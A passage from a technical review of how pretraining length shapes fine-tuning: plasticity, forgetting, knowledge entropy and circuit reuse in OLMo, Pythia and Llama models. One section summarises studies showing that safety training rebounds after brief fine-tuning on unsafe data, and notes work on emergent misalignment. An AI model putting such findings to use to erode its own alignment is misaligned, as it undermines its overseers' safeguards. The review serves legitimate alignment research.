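| 424,000 | 1.8T | 0.010 | 0.297 |
| 505,000 | 2.1T | 0.030 | 0.304 |
| 592,000 | 2.5T | 0.027 | 0.297 |
| 738,000 | 3.1T | 0.021 | 0.264 |
| Final release | 3.1T | −0.005 | 0.290 |

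The last column shows a growing gain from fine-tuning, while the untuned model's scores on these datasets stayed flat. Pretraining was therefore improving the model in a way that only fine-tuning revealed. Mechanism reuse would produce this pattern if pretraining built useful circuits that the model did not yet apply to the task. But Sun and Dredze examined only scores, not the network's internals, and nearly all of the growth in the gain came before 1.4 trillion tokens.

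It is hard to tell whether the gain then falls. It drops from 0.304 at 2.1 trillion tokens to 0.264 at step 738,000, but the final release, which should be almost the same model, gains 0.290. The difference of 0.026 between those last two gains is larger than the spread between 1.4 and 2.5 trillion tokens. Sun and Dredze did not repeat fine-tuning runs to measure chance variation, so their results can't distinguish a plateau from a slight decline. For the same pretraining run, Springer and colleagues later reported a decline after instruction tuning.

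Fine-tuning also caused forgetting, but the amount depended more on the task than on the checkpoint. After training on classification tasks, where the model chooses a label, scores on text-generation tasks fell by 61.4% on average. After training on generation, classification scores changed by only 0.3%, but the untuned model had scored at chance level on those tasks, so its scores could not fall much. Training on MNLI improved results on other inference datasets, while training on PAWS worsened results on other paraphrase datasets. The length of pretraining had no clear effect on either. The final checkpoint of Llama-3-8B lost 61.0% on generation after classification training, about the same as OLMo-1B.

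Longer pretraining made the fine-tuned model less dependent on the prompt's format. Early checkpoints did well only if the test prompt had the same format as the fine-tuning examples, whereas later ones did about as well with an ordinary written instruction as with that format.

The choice of model may make these results look stronger than they are. Sun and Dredze also tried RedPajama-INCITE, another model with public checkpoints, but dropped it partly because fine-tuning improved it very little. They also chose only among low learning rates, 0.00002 and below, and the next study suggests that this matters a great deal.

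### Knowledge entropy

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for a reason why long-trained models might find new facts harder to learn. They focused on the feed-forward layers, which process each token's internal representation separately. If x is the list of numbers that represents the token, the layer computes

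FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_m v_m

K and V are weight matrices with m rows each, and f is a simple nonlinear function. Each row of V is a memory vector, v₁ to v_m. K and f produce the coefficients c₁ to c_m, which determine how much of each memory vector goes into the output. Earlier research had found factual and linguistic information in these vectors, so the coefficients roughly show which stored information the model uses.

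Knowledge entropy measures how evenly a model uses its memory vectors. Kim and colleagues average the absolute size of each coefficient over many texts, call the result c̄ᵢ, and convert these averages into shares that add up to one:

pᵢ = c̄ᵢ / (c̄₁ + … + c̄_m)

H(layer) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The model's knowledge entropy is the sum of H over all layers. A layer with four memory vectors has an entropy of 1.39 if each vector's share is 0.25, and 0.94 if the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

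Kim and colleagues measured knowledge entropy on 2,000 texts from the start of OLMo's pretraining data and found that it fell steadily during pretraining in both OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. It fell in every layer, and most in the last. The trend was the same on web text and medical abstracts, and it also appeared in Pythia-1.4B.

The change is small, however. In the team's comparison of text collections, OLMo-1B's total stays between about 143.3 and 143.9. If a single layer went from using all its memory vectors equally to using only half of them, the total would fall by ln 2, or 0.69, which is more than the observed decline. So late checkpoints use their memory vectors a little less evenly, but most of the vectors are still in use.

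The team argues that this matters because the update to each memory vector is proportional to its coefficient, so the most-used vectors also change most. If use becomes more concentrated, new facts should repeatedly overwrite the same vectors, which would make those facts harder to store and damage what the vectors already hold.

### Late checkpoints learn fewer new facts and forget more

To test this, Kim and colleagues continued training OLMo checkpoints on about 210 million tokens of medical abstracts, mixed with 130 paragraphs about invented people and things. Some paragraphs appeared once and others in ten paraphrases. They measured the relative improvement in the log probability of the right answers to 1,950 test items about these paragraphs. They measured forgetting as the relative fall in average accuracy on six general benchmarks. The main runs used a learning rate of 0.0004. The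 results below are for OLMo-1B.

| | 0.5T tokens | 1.5T | 2.3T | 3.1T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning rate 0.0004** | | | | |
| New facts learned | 25.2% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| Forgetting | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 19.5% |
| Benchmark average afterwards | 54.0 | 54.6 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| **Learning rate 0.0001** | | | | |
| New facts learned | 21.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 22.6% |
| Forgetting | 2.4% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 7.3% |
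| Benchmark average afterwards | 58.9 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 59.9 |

At the higher rate, the final checkpoint did worse on both measures. The forgetting figures imply that its benchmark average started at about 64.6, compared with 60.3 for the earliest checkpoint in the table. It therefore went from more than 4 points ahead to 2 points behind, which meets the definition of catastrophic overtraining.

At the lower learning rate, the final checkpoint learned slightly more than the earliest one, so the loss of plasticity had almost disappeared. It still forgot three times as much, but the amount was small enough that it kept part of its lead. Greater sensitivity would explain this, though the team did not measure how far the weights moved. At a rate of 0.001, by contrast, the final checkpoint's learning fell to 5.0%, against 17.3% for the earliest. With much larger batches, the final checkpoint collapsed,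 which the team attributes to too short a warmup.

This may be why Sun and Dredze saw little decline in the same model. Their highest learning rate was one twentieth of that used in the main runs here, though they also used smaller batches and different tasks.

The gap between the earliest and latest checkpoints was wider on unfamiliar text. The latest checkpoint's learning score was 6.4 points lower than the earliest's on medical abstracts, compared with 3.4 points lower on ordinary web text, which more closely resembles OLMo's pretraining data. The trend does not depend on the 1B model's extreme ratio of tokens to parameters. OLMo-7B, pretrained on roughly 2.5 trillion tokens, or only about 360 per parameter, also learned less and forgot more as its pretraining went on.

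### Making inactive memory vectors more active

Across checkpoints, knowledge entropy correlated at 0.94 with learning new facts and at −0.96 with forgetting. These correlations are weak evidence of causation, because anything that changes steadily during a run, including the token count, would correlate with both. Kim and colleagues therefore intervened on the final checkpoint.

In each layer, the team picked the half of the memory vectors with the lowest average coefficients and enlarged the weights in K that produce those coefficients. They multiplied each vector's weights by q × (the layer's average coefficient / the vector's own average), where q is a factor they chose. For example, if the layer average is 0.10 and a vector's average is 0.02, then q = 1 gives a multiplier of 5, which raises the vector's average to the layer's. The team then repeated the training on medical abstracts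 and invented facts.

With q at 1 or above, the modified checkpoint generally learned more and forgot less than the original. With q = 0.5, which made many of the inactive vectors even less active, it did worse on both. The change helped late checkpoints most, but it lowered the final performance of the checkpoints at 0.5 and 1.5 trillion tokens. Similar changes to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, helped less.

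This is better evidence than the correlations, but it does not show that falling knowledge entropy is the main cause. Even after the change, the final checkpoint did worse than a mid-run checkpoint with similar entropy, so something else must have changed during pretraining. Multiplying weights also alters the network's outputs before any new training, and it enlarges later updates to the affected vectors. The improvement could come from spreading updates more widely, as the team argues, or from another effect of the rescaling.

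### Resistance and rebound

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied what happens when a second round of fine-tuning contradicts the first. Their main interest was alignment, training meant to make a model behave as people intend, for example by giving safe answers. They call the tendency to return to the outputs that pretraining produced elasticity, and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution of outputs. Rebound means that a model returns to that distribution faster when fine-tuned in the opposite direction if the earlier fine-tuning moved it further away. Both terms describe measured losses and outputs, not a goal that the model pursues.

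To test resistance, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on each of three datasets, saving three checkpoints per run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones (forward), and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, though the margin ranged from substantial (0.167 against 0.235) to almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721). The test is flawed because the two directions use different answers as training text. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers, the backward loss will be lower even if returning to the original distribution is no easier.

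To test rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They ran the same test with safe and then unsafe answers from the BeaverTails dataset. Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B behaved alike in both tests. Models fine-tuned on more positive reviews or safe answers scored higher at first, but they lost that advantage quickly after a small amount of negative or unsafe data, and the decline then slowed.

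Rebound grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones showed a faster initial drop followed by a slower decline. Rebound also grew with pretraining tokens, both in TinyLlama checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens and, on film reviews, in checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion. The team found the same two trends on film reviews when the second round used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. When they reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, rebound still increased with model size. They report these results as curves and give no single number for the strength of rebound, so we can't compare the effect of ten times the parameters with that of ten times the tokens.

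Here, more parameters and more pretraining tokens both make the effects of fine-tuning less lasting. This seems to conflict with Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that larger pretrained models forget a first fine-tuning task less. But their second task was only different from the first, whereas positive and negative reviews require opposite outputs.

Rebound may also be the same thing as plasticity. The scaling law of Zhang and colleagues implies that a larger or longer-trained model learns more from the same number of examples. Such a model would also learn more from a few hundred negative reviews, so its positive score would fall faster even without any special pull towards its pretrained state. A better test would use a second dataset unrelated to the first.

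### The compression argument

Ji and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect elasticity. A model that predicts text well can compress it well, because standard coding methods need about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. The team therefore treats training as joint compression of three datasets: a large pretraining set D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂ and an even smaller set D₃ that disturbs the model. They define k as the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l as the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. Their main theorem is

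dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are normalized compression rates for D₁ and D₂, and Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 1 trillion tokens and alignment 10 million, k is 100,000. Adding some of D₃ would then change the compression of the alignment data on the order of 100,000 times as much as that of the pretraining data. The team compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

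The result depends on strong assumptions:

- All text consists of zeros and ones, arranged in a branching tree of possible continuations. A model captures this tree perfectly down to some depth, which increases with the model's size, and captures nothing below it.
- The datasets are independent, and the probabilities in each tree follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, so that a few continuations carry much of the weight. The team considers this the theory's main limitation.
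- The model compresses all three datasets together. Real fine-tuning comes after pretraining and usually leaves the pretraining data out, so the order of training, the learning rate and the number of steps have no place in the theorem.

Even under its assumptions, the theorem does not predict the trends in the experiments. In the proof, when k is large, the change for the alignment data shrinks roughly as 1/k and the change for the pretraining data as 1/k². Tripling the pretraining tokens would triple the ratio between the two changes but cut the alignment data's own change to about a third, so the theorem does not predict faster rebound. Model size affects only the depth of the tree and does not appear in the final formula. The team leaves the quantitative effect of model size to future work.

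The team also reads a higher normalized rate as worse compression, but this rate is a constant minus the ordinary compression rate, so a higher value should mean better compression. The theory therefore adds little to the experimental evidence for rebound.

### How far learning-rate decay could explain the trends

According to Kim and colleagues, the final OLMo checkpoint had the most decayed learning rate, and the midpoint of the run was also about the midpoint of the schedule. All the OLMo results above therefore mix the effects of token count and learning-rate decay.

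The timing of the decline fits learning-rate decay rather well. Between 0.5 and 1.5 trillion tokens, the token count tripled, but learning of new facts fell by only 0.4 points. Between 1.5 and 3.1 trillion, the token count doubled and learning fell by 6.0 points. If OLMo-1B followed a cosine schedule that ended at 10% of the peak, its learning rate would have fallen from about 94% of the peak to 55% in the first interval, and from 55% to 10% in the second, which is a much steeper proportional drop. The plateau that Sun and Dredze found could likewise result from both a continuing benefit from more text and growing harm from decay.

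Pythia-1.4B gives reason to doubt that learning-rate decay is enough by itself to reduce plasticity. The model's ability to learn new facts was still improving when its run ended, after about 300 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues think the run was too short to reach the point where OLMo-1B began to decline. If Pythia's learning rate had fallen to a low value by the end, as in most runs, then decay did not reduce plasticity in a model with relatively little pretraining. The loss of plasticity may require both a long run and a low final rate.

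Ji and colleagues do not report a learning-rate schedule for TinyLlama. A cosine decay to 10% of the peak over 3 trillion tokens would put the learning rate at about 33% of the peak at 2.0 trillion tokens, 16% at 2.5 trillion and 10% at 3.0 trillion, so decay could explain the trend among these checkpoints. It would poorly explain the trend in the earlier set, where the rate would still be almost 100% of the peak at 0.1 trillion, 94% at 0.5 trillion and about 78% at 1.0 trillion. But the earlier checkpoints come from a period when a model is still improving quickly, and faster learning from the negative reviews could produce the same trend. Sun and Dredze also list an inconsistency in TinyLlama's training history, caused by the token that marks the beginning of a text.

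Decay is less likely to explain the trend with size, because the Qwen comparison uses released models, not checkpoints from partway through a run. But the team gives neither the schedules nor the token counts for the three sizes, so the models may differ in more than parameter count. None of the 2024 studies varied the schedule separately from the token count, though Yano and colleagues later did.

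### Replications and related studies in 2025 and 2026

In the closest replication, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of a newer model, OLMo-2-1B, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. With longer pretraining, the tuned model's loss on new examples from this dataset kept falling, but its loss on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions, stopped improving. The AlpacaFarm loss rose according to the paper's text, but levelled off according to a figure caption.

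Li and colleagues also tuned each checkpoint separately on AlpacaFarm and had another language model compare the result with the Anthropic-HH version. The Anthropic-HH version's win rate fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining lengthened. Both versions changed with the checkpoint, so the drop shows that the gap between them widened, not that the Anthropic-HH version became worse in absolute terms. The experiment also used public checkpoints, so the uncertainty about decay applies here too.

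Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained a 1B model on mathematical text, fine-tuned checkpoints from the run and then applied reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Longer pretraining raised final performance and sped up improvement during reinforcement learning. But they pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, at most about 200 per parameter, which is well short of the point where OLMo-1B began to decline. In parallel chess experiments with models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, more pretraining also consistently improved results after fine-tuning.

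Comparing different models gives weaker support. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes training six models further on newer text, then testing them on events after each model's original cutoff date. Models with more tokens per parameter tended to gain less (rank correlation −0.63), though the pattern held without exception only when Llama-3.1-8B was excluded. Five of the six models also improved on questions about earlier events, so there was no general forgetting. The ratio may not be the cause of the smaller gains, because the sample is small and the models also differ in architecture and training text.

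Later safety work has mostly varied things other than the length of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when safety-related data enters pretraining, and under ordinary use the models were safest when it entered in the middle. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tests GPT-4o and 12 open models for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. "Overtrained" here means fine-tuned for too many steps, not pretrained for long. Fine-tuning on insecure code for 40 steps caused emergent misalignment, but stopping at step 8 avoided it without losing performance on the task.

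In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) returned to rebound, using Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They reproduced the rapid reversal and showed that it works in both directions: a few steps on harmless data removed most of the bad behaviour from models fine-tuned to misbehave. They also ran the missing test with unrelated data, fine-tuning models on general instructions after safety training. Safe behaviour still declined, so learning from contradictory examples cannot fully explain rebound. The decline was faster when the safety examples had been narrow, such as refusals that all followed one template.

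Huang and colleagues also found that the reversal is incomplete. They trained models in one direction, reversed the training until the scores were back near their starting level, and then repeated the original training. Models that had received more of the original training the first time relearned the behaviour faster, although their scores had looked the same just before the repeat. This difference would not exist if the reversal had simply returned the models to their pretrained state. The team did not compare models at different stages of pretraining, so it remains unknown whether longer pretraining makes this remaining effect stronger or weaker.

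## 2023 to 2026: whether later checkpoints offer fine-tuning more circuits to reuse

Apart from knowledge entropy, the evidence so far consists of scores, losses and outputs. These show that longer pretraining changes what fine-tuning does, but not whether additional circuits are the reason. To find out, researchers need to know when circuits form during pretraining and what fine-tuning then does to them. Several teams have studied one or the other, but very few have studied both in the same models.

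### Simple circuits form early, whatever the model's size

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits through the pretraining of the Pythia models, using four tasks that even small models can learn. In indirect object identification, the model must finish a sentence such as "When Anna and Ben met for lunch, Anna passed the salt to" with the name that has appeared only once. The other three tasks require a pronoun that fits a name, a verb that agrees with its subject, and an end year later than a start year.

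Researchers find such circuits by patching. They run the model on the normal sentence and on a corrupted one, here one where Ben passes the salt and the right answer becomes Anna. They then run the normal sentence again, but replace one component's output with its output from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for Ben weakens, that component matters. Testing every connection this way would be slow, so Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while the others carried corrupted values.

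The best-understood components in these circuits are attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens. Successor heads, which raise the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Performance on each task rose as its heads appeared. The team found circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and measured only performance in larger models, up to 12 billion. Above a certain size, which depended on the task, extra parameters did not speed up learning. On indirect object identification, the two largest models learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

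So when these circuits form depends on the total number of training tokens rather than the number per parameter. Eight billion tokens is 50 per parameter for Pythia-160M but about 3 for Pythia-2.8B. It is also less than 3% of Pythia's 300-billion-token run, so the rest of the run cannot have helped fine-tuning by adding these circuits. Harder abilities may depend on circuits that form much later. Tigges and colleagues caution that complex tasks might show different trends, partly because models could solve them in more ways.

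After the circuits had formed, individual heads kept changing roles, but performance and the algorithm for indirect object identification stayed stable. In this algorithm, some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this information on, and name movers use it to copy the other name. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role near the end of the run, just as another head took it up. At each checkpoint, the team measured how much of each step of the algorithm came from heads of the expected types. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, with no sudden shift when individual heads changed roles.

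Larger models used more heads for the same role, and their circuits tended to change less from one checkpoint to the next. The extra heads might make these circuits harder to break, because they could compensate for a damaged head. But the study included no fine-tuning, so it did not test this.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) followed a much longer run, OLMo-2-1B's pretraining on about 4 trillion tokens. They found a circuit for each example of a task and measured what share of it consisted of components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples. This share peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. A late checkpoint may therefore handle examples of the same task in more varied ways, which could mean either that it has more circuits available or that its circuits are less orderly. The model's accuracy on the tasks was near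 chance for most of pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether the components helped it do the tasks.

### When fine-tuning wraps an old ability and when it alters it

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what fine-tuning does to an ability that a model already learned in pretraining. They used artificial tasks so that they knew which abilities each model had. In the main experiment, they pretrained models with about 3 million parameters on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter appears in a string. The letter to count was usually *a*, but it was *b* in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting examples, depending on the model. They then fine-tuned each model to count only *b*. In some fine-tuning sets, they made the number of *b*s always one more than the number of *a*s, so that a model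 could use the shortcut of counting *a* and adding one.

If *b* had been common in pretraining, the models generally learned to count it properly, unless every fine-tuning example contained the shortcut. If *b* had been rare, they relied much more on the shortcut. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small change that adapts the old ability to the new task. When they deleted the 5 to 15 neurons that most obstructed counting *a*, models fine-tuned at a low learning rate regained accuracy on *a* and lost it on *b*. In most cases, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations (a probe) could still recover the number of *a*s after fine-tuning.

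The team also trained the models to count *a* again, a test they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had seen *b* often in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely seen it took about 3,000. A comparison model that first learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn *a*.

Fine-tuning did not always leave the old ability intact. When *b* had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was higher, the probes recovered less information about *a*. The team also fine-tuned models whose weights they had set by hand to run a counting program. At the highest learning rate, fine-tuning damaged the program so badly that a little reverse fine-tuning could not restore it. So whether fine-tuning wraps an ability or alters it depends on both the learning rate and what the model learned in pretraining.

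A test on a more realistic model gave similar results. The team pretrained a 91M model on children's stories and fine-tuned it to stop writing plot twists, even when the prompt asked for them. Twists then appeared in 12% of its stories, but 30 steps of reverse fine-tuning raised this to 56%. A model that had never seen stories with twists also started at 12% and reached only 31% after the same training. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each came from a very small sample. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. The fine-tuned models recovered within 30 to 300 steps, while the comparison model never reached the same loss.

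### Longer pretraining could protect the old ability

Jain and colleagues also varied the length of pretraining while keeping model size constant. The table compares models with 50,000 and 200,000 pretraining steps, each fine-tuned for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 on data without the shortcut. All of them could count *a* almost perfectly before fine-tuning.

| Share of *b* in pretraining | Pretraining steps | Accuracy on *b* before fine-tuning | Accuracy on *b* after | Accuracy on *a* after |
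|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 5.2% | 99.8% | 9.3% |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 27.1% | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 50,000 | 15.8% | 99.8% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 200,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 85.3% |
| 30% | 50,000 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 73.7% |
| 30% | 200,000 | 99.9% | 100% | 97.5% |

With *b* at 10%, the model with longer pretraining learned to count *b* before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then had little to add, and the model mostly kept its ability to count *a*. Mechanism reuse would produce this result. With *b* at 30%, both models could already count *b*, yet the longer-trained one still forgot less. With *b* at 0.1%, neither model had learned to count *b* well, and both lost most of their ability to count *a*.

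This is the opposite of catastrophic overtraining. The models probably hadn't seen too little text for it to appear. If pretraining used the same batch size as fine-tuning, 200,000 steps would be about 5 billion tokens, or 1,600 per parameter. So a high ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't necessarily make a model forget more, at least on a task this simple.

The result was less reliable at higher learning rates. At 0.0001, the longer-trained model with *b* at 10% kept 92.6% accuracy on *a*, but the one with *b* at 30% kept only 14.7%. That order has no obvious explanation, so chance may strongly affect single runs. At the same rate, pruning neurons could partly restore counting of *a* if *b* had been common in pretraining, mainly in the models with 200,000 pretraining steps. This suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed rather than erased the old circuit in the longer-trained models.

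### The same circuit before and after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, made a similar comparison in a full-sized language model, Llama-7B. They tested it and three fine-tuned versions on entity tracking, in which the text states which object is in each of seven lettered boxes and the model must name the contents of one. Other developers had made two of the versions, Vicuna by training on conversations and Goat by training on arithmetic with LoRA. The team made the third, FLoat, by full fine-tuning on the same arithmetic data.

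In Llama-7B, the team found a circuit of 72 attention heads. Some of these detect the position of the correct box in the text, others pass this position on, and a group called Value Fetchers uses it to find the object and copy it to the output. The team then tested the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average.

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
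|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% |

Fine-tuning on arithmetic made the original circuit better at a task that was not in the training data. When the team searched for circuits directly in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the existing ones, so fine-tuning kept the algorithm but more than doubled the number of heads that carry it out.

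To locate the improvement, the team ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same text and replaced the output of one group of heads in Llama-7B with that group's output in the fine-tuned model. Replacing the Value Fetchers' output raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, and replacing the output of the heads that pass on the position gave a substantial part of the gain. These replacements could work only if both models represented the information in compatible ways, which supports the view that fine-tuning reuses the existing circuit. They do not show that fine-tuning changed the Value Fetchers' weights, because those heads come at the end of the circuit and an improvement in any earlier step would also change their output.

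Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B." In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting the output of just eight attention heads to what it was without the hint restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of such cases. These heads existed before fine-tuning. Copying the base model's weights for the main heads into a fine-tuned model barely changed how often it abandoned correct answers, so fine-tuning had mostly changed other parts of the model.

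The model needed little fine-tuning to start using these heads. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B rarely answered correctly in chat format, so there were few correct answers that a hint could change. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained hints, it followed hints in chat format at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Without hints, it answered 48% to 54% of questions correctly, compared with 73% for the model fine-tuned on more examples. This is strong evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can activate an existing circuit. But the study used only final pretrained models, so it doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have needed more examples.

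### Signs that fine-tuning also reorganizes circuits

Other comparisons found larger changes. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes further training of a 1B Llama model on new text. The overlap between the model's circuit for recalling facts and the original circuit dropped sharply as soon as training began, and it kept falling. Yet the components of the original circuit performed best in the last few passes through the data. So a model may still be able to use its old circuit even when the overlap is low.

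*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) goes further and argues that Mistral-7B lacks some of the mechanisms needed for indirect object identification before fine-tuning, because the circuit its method predicts for the fine-tuned model has notably more intermediate components than the base model's circuit. But the extra components may only add capacity to existing steps, as the extra heads in Goat did.

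A circuit can reproduce a model's wrong answers as faithfully as its right ones, so finding a circuit in the base model doesn't show that it is useful. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports circuits that reproduced over 80% of Pythia-1.4B's behaviour on most of the mathematical tasks studied, both before and after fine-tuning, even though the model's accuracy differed greatly between the two.

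High overlap can also mislead, since circuits found before and after fine-tuning might share mainly general-purpose components. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When they used one method to find circuits for different tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. When they used two methods on the same task, it was only 0.23. With the first method, disabling another task's circuit also reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own. Prakash and colleagues found that random sets of heads, equal in size to their circuit, scored almost zero on entity tracking. This rules out chance as the reason for overlap, but not shared general-purpose components.

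### Two predictions that can both be true

If additional pretraining gives a model more mechanisms that fine-tuning can reuse, later checkpoints should need smaller and more local weight changes to learn a given task. If it makes the model's mechanisms more brittle, weight changes of the same size should damage later checkpoints more than earlier ones.

These predictions are compatible, because a more sensitive checkpoint may also need smaller changes. Close to a minimum of the pretraining loss, the rise in loss is roughly

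ΔL ≈ ½ s d²

where d is the distance the weights move and s is the sensitivity in that direction. Suppose a late checkpoint is three times as sensitive as an early one but needs to move only half as far to learn the task. Its forgetting will be 3 × (½)², or 0.75 times that of the early checkpoint. If the training recipe moves both checkpoints equally far, however, the late one will forget three times as much. The same checkpoint can thus be easier to fine-tune with one learning rate and harder with another.

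How much a late checkpoint helps also depends on the task. It can need less fine-tuning to learn a skill if it already has most of the circuit, but existing circuits help less with facts about invented people. Along with the difference in learning rates, this may help explain why Kim and colleagues found a clear decline in late OLMo-1B checkpoints and Sun and Dredze did not.

Some measurements support the prediction that fine-tuning changes later checkpoints less. Intrinsic dimension fell during RoBERTa-Base's pretraining, though it does not measure how far the weights must move. Jain and colleagues' pruning results suggest that fine-tuning makes more localized changes after longer pretraining, but only in tiny models. A better test, which no one seems to have run, would be to fine-tune checkpoints from one language model's pretraining to equal performance on the same task, then measure how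 far the weights move and how many heads change.

Kim and colleagues found more forgetting in later OLMo checkpoints at a fixed learning rate, whereas Jain and colleagues found less in their longer-trained models. Neither result is a direct test of brittleness, because the same learning rate and number of steps can change two checkpoints' weights by different amounts. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem by adding random noise of equal size to each checkpoint. Later work measured how far a model's internal features rotate during fine-tuning.

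Measures of representation geometry are a poor substitute for these tests because they don't reliably predict performance. Li and colleagues applied measures including the effective number of dimensions to the representations of OLMo-2 and Pythia checkpoints, and found three phases during pretraining. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examines a related measure, the effective rank of the output matrix, in 108 OLMo models. Models with higher effective rank generally performed better, but many high-rank models did badly and some low-rank ones did well.

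Tracking individual features could be more informative. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares Pythia after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens using crosscoders, which learn a single set of features to describe the activations of several checkpoints. One feature, which detects the word fragment "-ans", had 53% of its total measured effect at the first of these checkpoints and 15% at the last. The same method could compare each checkpoint with its fine-tuned version.

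No published study seems to compare circuits before and after fine-tuning across both several pretraining token counts and several model sizes.

| Study | Several token counts | Several sizes | Before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jain and colleagues | Yes, in 3M models | No | Yes |
| Prakash and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

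A team could make a first attempt with the Pythia models by fine-tuning several sizes from checkpoints at several token counts, choosing the best learning rate for each, and recording the circuits and how far the weights move. But only the smaller Pythia models have token-to-parameter ratios close to OLMo-1B's, so the experiment could not show whether large models with equally high ratios behave the same way.

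## 2025: longer pretraining gave a worse fine-tuned model

Springer and colleagues asked whether extra pretraining still helps once a developer has fine-tuned the model, and found a case where it did not. They then pretrained small models of their own to find out why. They attribute the result to progressive sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model is pretrained, the more damage a weight change of a given size does.

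### OLMo-1B at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens

The team fine-tuned six checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pretraining run, taken after about 0.04, 0.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.35 and 3.1 trillion tokens. The paper rounds the last two to 2.3 and 3 trillion. They used three datasets:

- Anthropic-HH has 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The team trained only on the preferred answers.
- TÜLU has 490,000 examples, of which the team used a random 200,000.
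- LLaVA teaches a language model to answer questions about images. Training first fits an adapter between an image model and the language model, then trains the whole language model.

For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.0002 (five rates for LLaVA) and kept the one that scored best on the new task. This deals with the simplest objection, that one arbitrary learning rate happened to suit the earlier checkpoints.

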